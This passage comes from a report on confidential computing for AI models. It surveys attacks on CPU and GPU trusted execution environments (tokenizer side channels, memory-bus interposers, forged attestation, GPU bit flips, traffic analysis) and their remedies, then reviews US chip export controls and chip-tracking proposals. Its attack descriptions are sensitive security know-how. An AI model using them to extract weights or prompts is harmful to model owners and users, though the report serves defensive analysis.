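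| US Social Security numbers recovered exactly | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Credit card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The first two rows come from single-sentence questions, and another language model cleaned up the recovered text. The other two come from 500 invented personal profiles, without that clean-up. All the figures are for an attacker who has already found the vocabulary.

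These experiments ran small models, with one billion parameters each, entirely on the CPU. Hornetz and colleagues argue that the attack would work just as well if the model ran on a GPU, because tokenization would normally still happen on the CPU. Their argument is convincing as far as the hardware goes, since the GPU's protection can't help with a prompt that has already leaked. But they tested llama.cpp in a CVM with a single processor core, and a busy GPU server would use different tokenizer code and handle many users at once.

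The attack also slows the tokenizer. Under attack, Llama 3.2's tokenizer took 62 milliseconds to process a single question, a delay a user wouldn't notice. If the question had about 12 tokens and the time grows in proportion to length, a 10,000-token prompt would take about 50 seconds. An attacker on a busy server would probably have to choose which users to target. The model's answers are also at risk because the CPU turns its output tokens back into text, and Hornetz and colleagues say the method could easily be adapted to recover those answers.

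### Who should fix the tokenizer

Hornetz and colleagues told Intel and several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, about the attack in November 2025. Intel replied in a security announcement, *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the TEE can prevent this kind of attack if developers follow Intel's guidelines. AMD said in a bulletin of the same name (2026) that the techniques were already known and fell outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It advised developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

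The four techniques in *TDXRay* are specific to Intel, but AMD also leaves the monitoring of page accesses out of its threat model, and other researchers have carried out cache attacks on AMD's CVMs.

Developers can fix the tokenizer, as the vendors say, by storing its vocabulary in a data-oblivious table, which makes every lookup appear the same from outside, whatever the word. When Hornetz and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2's vocabulary, lookups became 53 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds each. At three microseconds each, 10,000 lookups would add 30 milliseconds, far less than a large model needs to process the prompt. *OTRO* (2026) also proposes a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text.

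The reply works less well as a general answer because a confidential virtual machine (CVM) is supposed to run existing software without extensive changes. If the host can watch memory accesses, developers have to examine every program that handles a secret, including libraries they didn't write.

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked a TDX machine that ran a model on the CPU with PowerInfer, a serving program that saves time by skipping weights a token doesn't need. The choice of weights depends on the text, so the host could infer the text from the memory pages the program read. Watching only 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to recover prompts and answers with a BLEU score above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The attack slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%. It requires a copy of the base model's weights, and turning off weight skipping prevents it. A service that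 keeps its whole model on the GPU shouldn't be vulnerable, but one that skips weights in layers left on the CPU might be.

Changes to the processor or its firmware could protect more software at once. Intel could let customers turn off page blocking for CVMs that don't need to move between servers. It could also redesign the cache so that the host's accesses no longer interfere with the CVM's, but that would require new chips. Firmware fixes can also fail. Intel updated its TDX module to stop the host from running a CVM one instruction at a time, a technique that makes many attacks more precise. *TDXploit*, published in 2025, got around the update and stepped through instructions with over 99.99% accuracy, higher than without Intel's defence. Each step took about 3.7 milliseconds, though, so the slowdown would be easy to detect.

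The host may also be able to get its own code into a CVM at start-up. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, which uses TEEs, describes an attack called BadAML. The host gives every virtual machine tables that describe its hardware, and these can contain small programs that the operating system runs. A malicious program could read and write the CVM's private memory. Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on a machine with SEV-SNP.

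BadAML threatens weights more directly than *TDXRay*, because the attacker doesn't have to infer anything from access patterns. To prevent it, the CVM can restrict what these programs can do, or attestation can cover the tables. With attestation, the customer also needs reference values to compare the tables with. According to the post, Google Cloud didn't publish signed ones.

### What the channel to the GPU reveals

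Gu and colleagues also examined the six routes by which data crosses shared memory between the CVM and the GPU on their H100 test server. A hostile host can watch these routes with only software access.

| Route | Protection of the contents | What the host can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP, the GPU's resource manager | Encrypted | Queue positions, sequence numbers and the number of parts in each command |
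| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted | How long each transfer takes |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted | A marker that moves when a new fault occurs |
| Unified memory driver | Start-up commands signed, later ones encrypted | The start-up commands, their queue and their completion signals |
| Memory wiping | Signed | The wiping commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Unknown | Unknown |

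Gu and colleagues found no bulk data exposed in plaintext on any of the five routes they could examine, but the host could still learn something about the GPU's activity. They timed 4,394 transfers through the GSP and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. The number of parts in a command can also reveal what kind of command it is. Neither the timing nor the number of parts would reveal a prompt, but an operator might learn which operations the driver is performing.

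The possibility of interference is more worrying. The host can change the position markers in the command queue, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. It can also forge the signal that the GPU has finished wiping some memory, so the driver might reuse that memory too early. The reset between customers should still wipe everything. Gu and colleagues present these manipulations as possibilities and don't claim to have built a working attack from them.

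The sixth route matters most to customers because CUDA carries the weights, prompts and answers. The code for this route is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues marked its security as unknown. Their results support NVIDIA's account of the design but can't rule out a mistake in the part that handles this data.

Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue information as well as the commands, and making transfers take a constant time or adding random delays. NVIDIA could probably do most of this in drivers and firmware. The completion signals from SEC2 may be harder to fix, because SEC2 can't encrypt. Another part of the GPU would have to protect those signals, or NVIDIA would have to change the chip. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, but their paper doesn't include a reply.

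### Reading the memory bus for under $1,000

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory. WireTap took less than 45 minutes to extract a signing key from Intel's SGX, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

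The third attack, TEE.fail, also works on DDR5, which current servers use. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. They built the interposer with tweezers, a soldering iron and second-hand equipment for less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for such a set-up was about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system. The attack takes three minutes according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), or about 15 according to the Ritual employee's post.

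The attack works because memory encryption on these processors is deterministic. If the CVM writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the memory bus both times. The observer can't decrypt it but can recognise it. Suppose one address holds a patient's blood group, which has eight possible values. The observer sees at most eight ciphertexts there. If the observer knows which blood group the CVM was storing when one of them appeared, they can identify that blood group whenever the same ciphertext reappears at that address.

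Cryptographic keys can leak in a similar way. Signing software often keeps a small table of precomputed numbers and uses a few bits of the secret key to choose an entry. An observer who can recognise the ciphertext of each entry learns those bits, and repeated lookups reveal the whole key.

The encrypted channel between the CVM and the GPU avoids this by using a new IV for every message. Doing the same for main memory would mean storing and fetching an extra number for every block. Early versions of SGX used stronger encryption, but for no more than 512 MB of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave it up to support up to 1 TB.

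Software can partly make up for deterministic memory encryption. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes a proposal from the researchers to put a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of secret data, so that the same ciphertext never appears twice. This doubles the memory required, which is fine for a signing key, but 140 GB of weights would need another 140 GB.

### From a stolen CPU key to a false GPU check

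Chuang and colleagues used the attack on a fully updated machine with Intel's highest trust rating to steal the Intel-certified key that signs its attestation quotes. With that key, they could sign a quote with any measurements for software running outside a TEE. Combining the forged quote with a GPU report from another computer let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads with no protection.

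An attacker who can forge a quote could get past every check in the policy of the medical company that licensed its model to a hospital, without breaking the H100 or touching the hospital's server. The attacker forges a quote with the approved image hash, debug mode off and the broker's nonce, and obtains a fresh report from a genuine H100. This evidence passes the broker's checks, so the broker releases the key to the attacker, who can then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

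The stolen key can come from any Intel machine with a good trust rating, anywhere in the world. If a customer uses a well-guarded data centre but doesn't check that the attestation evidence comes from there, an attacker can steal a key from a server at home and use it to impersonate a machine in that data centre.

Protecting the attestation keys alone wouldn't solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues also extracted an application's own key directly from an SGX enclave, without using a forged quote. On AMD's processor, they recovered signing keys from software in a CVM. AMD's ciphertext-hiding feature didn't prevent this because it hides ciphertext only from the hypervisor, not from someone watching the memory bus.

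### Is it fair to call physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both say these attacks are outside their threat models because they require physical access. AMD plans no firmware update, and Intel says a firmware update can't change the memory encryption. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Which view is right depends on where the server is and which attackers the customer is worried about.

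The vendors' reply is reasonable for a large, guarded data centre where the customer mainly fears hackers. Google's sites have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security. An attacker would have to bring in an interposer, install it on the right server and remove it without anyone noticing. The Ritual employee's post calls this a "loud" attack because several people would probably have to know about it. It adds that a secret government order to the operator would be much quieter, and guards would not stop that.

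A customer who rents a server from a smaller company may not know who can enter the building. A technician alone with the machine could have enough time to attack it in 15 minutes, though they would also need control of the host's software. The customer should ask for proof of the server's location and find out how the building is guarded.

Intel is working on a way for operators to sign a statement that they control a particular processor, which would let customers reject evidence from unknown machines. The tools weren't available when the post appeared. Microsoft's Azure already includes a certificate showing that a CVM runs in its cloud. The post reports that Google's TDX evidence had nothing similar, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own machine and produce a quote that looked like one from Google's cloud.

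The vendors' reply leaves customers with little protection against a dishonest operator. The operator controls the host's software and can attach any device to the memory, so it needs only $1,000 of equipment to carry out TEE.fail. A signed statement of ownership doesn't help when the owner is the attacker. This is a serious problem for networks that let anyone contribute a server, and it also affects companies that rent GPUs from sellers they have no reason to trust.

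The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that removing the host from the trust boundary is a bad goal. She argues that the technology's real value is in making it too expensive to force a cloud provider to disclose customer data. A large provider also has a strong commercial reason not to attack its customers, since one whistleblower could ruin it. These protections seem to be what customers get from a reputable cloud today, but they are weaker than the industry's usual promise that customers don't have to trust the operator.

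### Bit flips in GPU memory

GPUBreach, disclosed in April 2026, is a Rowhammer attack on GPU memory, in which a program's memory accesses disturb neighbouring cells and flip some of their bits. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cybersecurity response team, says the attack works on GDDR6 memory. The attacker's program corrupts the tables that control access to GPU memory, which lets it read and write all of that memory. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that the attacker can then exploit flaws in NVIDIA's drivers to take full control of the computer.

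The published attack doesn't carry over directly to an H100 or B200 in confidential mode. It flipped bits in GDDR6, which doesn't show that the same flips are possible in the high-bandwidth memory these GPUs use. The attacker also has to run a program on the victim's GPU, but confidential mode gives the whole GPU to one CVM, so a hostile host can't simply start its own program next to the customer's.

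A malicious program inside the CVM would be a greater concern. A coding agent, for example, might run a script that an attacker has planted in its repository. If someone found a way to flip bits in an H100's memory, that script might reach the weights or other users' KV cache. In confidential mode the NVIDIA driver runs inside the CVM, so exploiting it would give the attacker control of the CVM and all its secrets. NVIDIA can fix driver flaws with updates, but stopping the bit flips may require error correction or different memory.

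The RTX PRO 6000 deserves separate testing because NVIDIA encrypts the data in the card's external memory, which could make a flipped bit harder to exploit. With many ciphers, changing one bit of ciphertext scrambles a whole block of plaintext, so the attacker can't choose the new value. The flip could still crash the program or make it produce wrong answers.

*PAGE404* (2026) showed that one customer can spy on another when NVIDIA's MIG feature divides a GPU between them. The attack measured small delays as data moved between system memory and GPU memory, and used them to estimate how many tokens the other customer's model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. NVIDIA doesn't support MIG for confidential containers, so a customer who uses them wouldn't share a GPU with another customer. If NVIDIA adds support later, it will have to deal with this leak.

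### Guessing an answer from its packets

Someone who can only watch the network may still learn something about a conversation, because TLS hides the contents of a message but not its approximate length. Chat services usually send each token as soon as the GPU generates it. If each token travels in its own message, an observer can subtract the fixed overhead and estimate how many characters the token has.

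Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers either "The tumour is benign" or "The tumour is malignant". The first three words produce the same sizes in both answers, but "malignant" is three letters longer than "benign", so an observer who expected one of these two answers could tell which it was. Real answers are much less predictable, and many different sentences produce the same sequence of sizes. The observer is therefore more likely to learn the subject than the exact words.

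Timing can also reveal information. With speculative decoding, for instance, predictable passages arrive faster than surprising ones. Carlini and Nasr measured models' response times and concluded, as quoted by Hornetz and colleagues, that a network observer can learn limited information, such as the topic of a conversation. Even the topic could matter a great deal to a patient or a company planning a merger.

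These attacks require no access to the server, and a TEE does nothing to prevent them. Anyone between the user and the service could attempt them, including an internet provider, the owner of an office network or the cloud operator.

The service can reduce the leak by padding its messages to a fixed size and sending several tokens together. If a model generates 20 tokens per second, sending a message every half second puts about ten tokens in each. The user waits slightly longer for the first words, but an observer can no longer measure each token separately. Fixed intervals also hide most of the variation in speed, though an observer can still see the total length of the answer unless the service pads that too.

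Changing the network traffic doesn't stop the operator from watching the staging buffer, where it can see when each decode step finishes. Token IDs in the buffer are all the same size, so they don't reveal word lengths. On a busy server, each step serves many users, which makes it harder to connect the timing to one conversation.

### Which leaks can be repaired

Many of the software leaks have practical remedies, but the physical attacks on current CPUs will remain possible as long as those chips are in use.

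| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it exposes | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TDXRay* | Control of the host's software | Prompts, and probably answers | Software can protect the tokenizer. Firmware could limit page blocking, but closing the cache leak needs new silicon. |
| *SparSEEty* | Control of the host's software and a copy of the base model | Prompts and answers, if the model runs on the CPU with this shortcut | Software, by turning off the shortcut |
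| BadAML | Control of the host's software | Anything in the CVM's private memory | Software or firmware, by restricting or measuring the tables |
| Leaks in the GPU channel | Control of the host's software | The timing, size and type of some operations, and possibly their order | Drivers and firmware for most, but SEC2's signals may need new silicon |
| WireTap and Battering RAM | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Secrets in protected memory, including SGX signing keys | New silicon. Location checks reduce the risk from stolen keys. |
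| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server with DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system | CPU attestation keys, and any secret released in response to forged evidence | New silicon. Location checks reduce the risk from stolen keys. |
| GPUBreach | A program running on the same GPU, with GDDR6 memory | GPU memory, then the system running the driver | Software for the driver flaws, but the bit flips may need new hardware |
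| Traffic analysis | A view of the network | The likely topic, and sometimes more | Software, by padding and grouping messages |

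## Which countries can obtain this hardware under export controls?

US export controls restrict AI chips mainly by how fast they compute, with no special treatment for confidential computing. NVIDIA builds confidential mode into its data-centre GPUs, most of which are fast enough to need a licence for some destinations. If a country can't buy these GPUs, a rule that took effect in November 2026 determines whether its companies can rent them abroad.

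### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It scores each chip by total processing performance (TPP). As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, TPP is twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the number of bits in each operation. The rate is doubled to count the multiplication and the addition separately. Counted that way, an H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. It does roughly twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so the score is the same.

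Since October 2023, the stricter chip category, 3A090.a, has covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test prevents manufacturers from avoiding the limit by selling several small chips in place of one big one. A second category, 3A090.b, covers somewhat slower data-centre chips. Two matching categories, 4A090.a and 4A090.b, cover computers and circuit boards that contain these chips.

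Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications for sales to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. They normally refuse applications for faster chips.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Category | Confidential mode | Sale to China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
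| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 GB/s | 3A090.a | Yes | Within the case-by-case limits |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | 3A090.a | Yes | Case by case, but NVIDIA has stopped shipping |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 4,000 GB/s | Below both | Not confirmed for this model | Needs a licence despite its low score |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | 3A090.a | Yes | Normally refused |
| RTX PRO 6000 | About 8,000 | About 1,600 GB/s | 3A090.a | Yes | Unclear |

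BIS doesn't publish scores for individual products. The figures for the H100, H200 and B200 are National Law Review's estimates, and those for the other two follow from NVIDIA's published speeds.

NVIDIA created the H20 to fit under the limits, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026). Its score is about 30 points below 2,400, where 3A090.b would normally start to apply. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China anyway, so staying under a published limit doesn't guarantee a sale. NVIDIA says it supports confidential computing on the Hopper platform, which includes the H20, but doesn't name that model on its product page.

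The RTX PRO 6000 is a Blackwell chip, and The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that the US bars Blackwell GPUs from China. But the January 2026 limits are based on speed and bandwidth, not chip generation, and this card is well below both limits. An exporter could probably apply for a licence, though BIS might not grant one.

Confidential mode relies on encryption, which the US also controls, but the encryption controls add no performance limit to those in the chip rules. Companies can ship most commercial encryption products to most countries without an individual licence. A manufacturer can't avoid the chip rules by classifying a GPU as an encryption product, because BIS has added paragraphs ending in ".z" to encryption and several other categories to cover products whose chips reach the thresholds. None of the conditions that BIS lists for selling an H200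 to China depends on whether the chip has a confidential mode.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

BIS issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of connections to other chips, so NVIDIA could still sell China fast chips with slower connections. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the revision replaced connection speed with performance density and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were getting chips through other places.

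In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The rule also covered closed-weight AI models and gave companies until 15 May to comply (JD Supra, 2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). It formally withdrew the rule 18 months later.

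The US began loosening its policy towards China in mid-2025, when it cleared the H20 for sale there. In December, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much faster H200, and BIS put this into a rule in January 2026. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued in BIS's press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports a related argument from inside the administration, that selling an older chip might slow China's efforts to build its own chips.

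The January rule comes with many conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what US customers have received. An American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the easier review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so NVIDIA has to bring them to the US first, where the government collects a 25% duty.

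BIS has since tightened other parts of the rules. In May 2026 it confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). On 19 November, BIS published a rule that covers remote access to chips and formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule.

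### What has reached China

In July 2026, the Commerce Department testified that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", although the US had permitted them for half a year. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May that the US had approved ten firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips, but that NVIDIA had delivered none. The firms had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

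NVIDIA's sales of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers then rose sharply, to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. If the 600,000 figure is right, NVIDIA presumably hadn't counted most of those chips as sales in that quarter, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, far less than an H200 costs.

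On 17 November, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China therefore has some H200s that could run in confidential mode, but by December it had no dependable way to buy more.

China also has chips that the US never approved, in unknown numbers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. According to the Indian Express, a study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell hardware. The patterns can't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

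### Renting the chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could apparently rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had advised that selling computing power wasn't an export, since the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant exception to that advice. According to National Law Review, several Southeast Asian countries became top importers of American AI chips as demand collapsed in China.

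Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to any data centre outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five racks of 72 B200s would exceed the limit. Data centres that share their work count together towards the limit.

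"Knows" has a broad meaning here. The seller must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew. The rule also applies to chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that data centres already providing this much access must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

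The limit matters much more for training than for inference. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s without reaching it if no other covered customer used the same data centre. That is enough for 94 eight-GPU servers, each able to run its own copy of Qwen3.5-397B. However, BIS says an older rule requires a seller to have a licence if one such company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, even at a small site. The new rule does not cover renting inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips.

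BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over cloud access, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale treats this as a sign that the authority is uncertain. National Law Review mocks BIS for claiming that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, nevertheless said that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

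Confidential mode makes the rule harder to follow. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also necessary when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for a covered company. An operator of confidential machines can check the customer's passport and ownership records, but can't read the memory to see which model the customer is training, as an ordinary operator could. It could ask for attestation instead. If the approved image can only serve one published model, a matching hash would show that the customer isn't training a different one, but not who receives the answers.

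### Buyers in four countries

An organisation's options depend on where it and its parent company are located, and sometimes on whether BIS has approved it by name. The table compares a hospital in Germany, organisations in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a Chinese internet company and a hospital in Kenya that would have to rent its GPUs abroad.

| Buyer | Buying chips | Renting chips |
|---|---|---|
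| German hospital | No chip licence | No limit under the remote-access rule |
| UAE government agency | No chip licence since July 2026 | No limit under the remote-access rule |
| Other UAE company | Licence, unless BIS has approved it by name | No limit, unless it has a parent in a covered country |
| Chinese internet company | Case by case up to the H200, with Blackwell normally refused | Limited abroad to 12 million TPP per data centre or linked group |
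| Kenyan hospital | No chip licence, but it may find no local supplier | No limit under the remote-access rule |

The German hospital needs no chip licence now that the November rule has removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. BIS wasn't enforcing that requirement for Germany anyway. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) explains that by July BIS was enforcing it only for certain groups of countries and for companies from embargoed countries. A Chinese company's German subsidiary would still need a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

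The UAE shows how much a government's relationship with Washington can change its access. In July 2026, BIS moved the country into a group of close partners and gave its government agencies access to advanced chips without a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that BIS must still approve each company by name, correcting reports that the whole country became licence-free. BIS has approved certain American AI companies and two from the UAE. The two Emirati firms must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) lists the country's promises to protect American technology among the reasons for the change.

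The UAE government's licence exemption doesn't cover government-owned corporations. A state hospital run by such a corporation might therefore need a licence for a server that a ministry could order without one. Buyers in other Gulf states, such as Saudi Arabia, still need a licence.

For the Kenyan hospital, US law is a smaller obstacle than price and supply. It could rent a single confidential H100 from Azure or Google Cloud today. A provider in Malaysia would need a licence for new chips, because the November rule added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. This gives American clouds an advantage in those five countries and may leave the hospital with fewer non-American providers.

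### Relying on American attestation services

All these buyers would check their GPUs against NVIDIA's certificates, and their CPUs against Intel's or AMD's. Even a ministry that owns its building, servers and software needs an American company's signature to verify that a GPU is genuine. A licence to buy the chip doesn't oblige NVIDIA to keep its reference measurements and revocation service available for as long as the chip lasts.

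If NVIDIA cut off a country, the GPUs there would keep working, and models running in ordinary mode would be unaffected. But a protected service that required a fresh revocation check would fail its next attestation, so it couldn't get its key after a restart. Local copies of NVIDIA's reference measurements and revocation records would help for a while, but they would gradually go out of date.

Copies don't help if the US government orders NVIDIA to misuse its signing keys, and a foreign ministry could not independently detect such misuse. This matters more to a ministry than to a company protecting trade secrets from a data centre's technicians. The Kenyan hospital's cloud provider, GPU maker and CPU maker might all be under the same government. If it chose a European cloud, a secret American order to the chip companies would not be enough, because someone would also need access to the European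 machine.

Engadget reports that Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200s, since the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. Attestation can't resolve that concern for a buyer who doesn't trust NVIDIA's signature.

### Chinese chips as an alternative

A Chinese system with its own certificates would avoid both American export licences and American attestation services. It would need a processor that runs CVMs and an accelerator that protects its own memory. Huawei makes a candidate for each, the Kunpeng server processor and the Ascend AI chip. Tom's Hardware describes the Ascend 910C as increasingly serviceable for training and inference but still slower than NVIDIA's chips.

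In 2024, Huawei researchers described Ascend-CC, a design in which the Ascend chip protects the model and the user's data without relying on the host. They reported little overhead in their own tests on Llama models, but those tests don't show how well a commercial product would resist an attacker.

Hygon, which developed its server processors from a licensed AMD design, also offers a kind of CVM. TLSLatch, a system for attesting TLS connections, ran on a Hygon machine, so people outside the company have at least used its attestation in practice. But that work didn't try to break into the CVM. Intel's and AMD's versions have had years of hostile testing, which found the flaws described in the previous section. A shorter list of published attacks on a Chinese chip could mean that the chip is safer or that fewer people have tried to attack it.

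Buying Chinese chips may also create legal risk outside China. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that the penalties can include imprisonment and the loss of export privileges. A Kenyan or Emirati organisation that also depends on American technology would have to take that warning seriously, regardless of how secure the Ascend is.

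### Using attestation to find a chip

Export officials would also like to use this technology to check that a GPU sold to Malaysia is still there. Attestation can identify the chip because each chip has its own key, and network delay can give an upper limit on how far away it is.

A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a nonce to a GPU that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and gets a signed answer after 8 milliseconds. The GPU can't be more than 800 km from Singapore, so it isn't in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A smuggler can only delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, not nearer.

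This calculation gives a looser distance limit if the GPU takes a long time to sign its answer. If 200 milliseconds pass between question and answer, the limit is 20,000 km, which is halfway round the world. The verifier would have to know how long signing takes and subtract it. The signing key must also stay inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could take the GPU to Shenzhen and leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the questions.

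In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software that can estimate a GPU's location using the chip's attestation features and the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers. The company planned to offer it on Blackwell first. Because customers choose whether to install it, a smuggler would leave it off, though it could help an honest cloud company keep track of its equipment or notice a theft.

NVIDIA could also revoke the certificate of a GPU it knew was stolen. The GPU would then fail attestation, making it hard to rent out as a confidential machine. But a developer could still train models on it in ordinary mode and lose nothing, so revocation would do little against the kind of smuggling that most worries U.S. officials.

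Attestation is better suited to protecting exported weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models, but BIS has now removed that control, so the models' owners have more say over where the weights go. An owner could send encrypted weights to a data centre in the UAE and release the key only to listed GPUs that also pass a location check. Moving a server would require unplugging it, which would clear the CVM's and GPU's memory, so the software would have to request the key again from the new location.

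That protection fails if the operator attacks the machine without moving it. The owner of a foreign data centre has all the access that TEE.fail requires. An American developer can use a location check to learn which country its weights are in, but must still decide whether to trust the people in the building.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" to help show whether anyone had diverted them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), this could be an inspection of the data centre, a signal from the chip or a company attestation. "Attestation" here means a statement by the company, not signed evidence from hardware.

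The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version doesn't require companies to add location tracking or a remote off-switch, and that the department can waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness. The bill does require chip makers to report signs of diversion.

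Supporters point to the smuggling cases. In Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, Republican congressman John Moolenaar says China is actively trying to get around the controls and cites prosecutions over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every exported chip to carry a tag showing its destination country.

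The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put it in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine. The claim that tracking is infeasible looks weak, since NVIDIA already has software that estimates location. But tracking does seem untested against owners who don't cooperate.

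Others think the bill asks too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that it allows "periodic" inspections, when only surprise visits would stop an owner from moving chips in or out beforehand. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also thinks a year is too long to wait. Unlike location signals, inspections work for servers with no internet connection, such as those of a defence company that keeps its models offline.

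Two related bills have moved forward with it. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would require licences for chips above a certain speed and ban companies from selling chips above a higher speed to countries of concern. It would also let Congress block individual licences. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a complaint that the bill would limit the president's freedom to bargain with China. The bill's sponsor, Brian Mast, answered that Congress already has such powers over arms sales. The other bill, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking machines.

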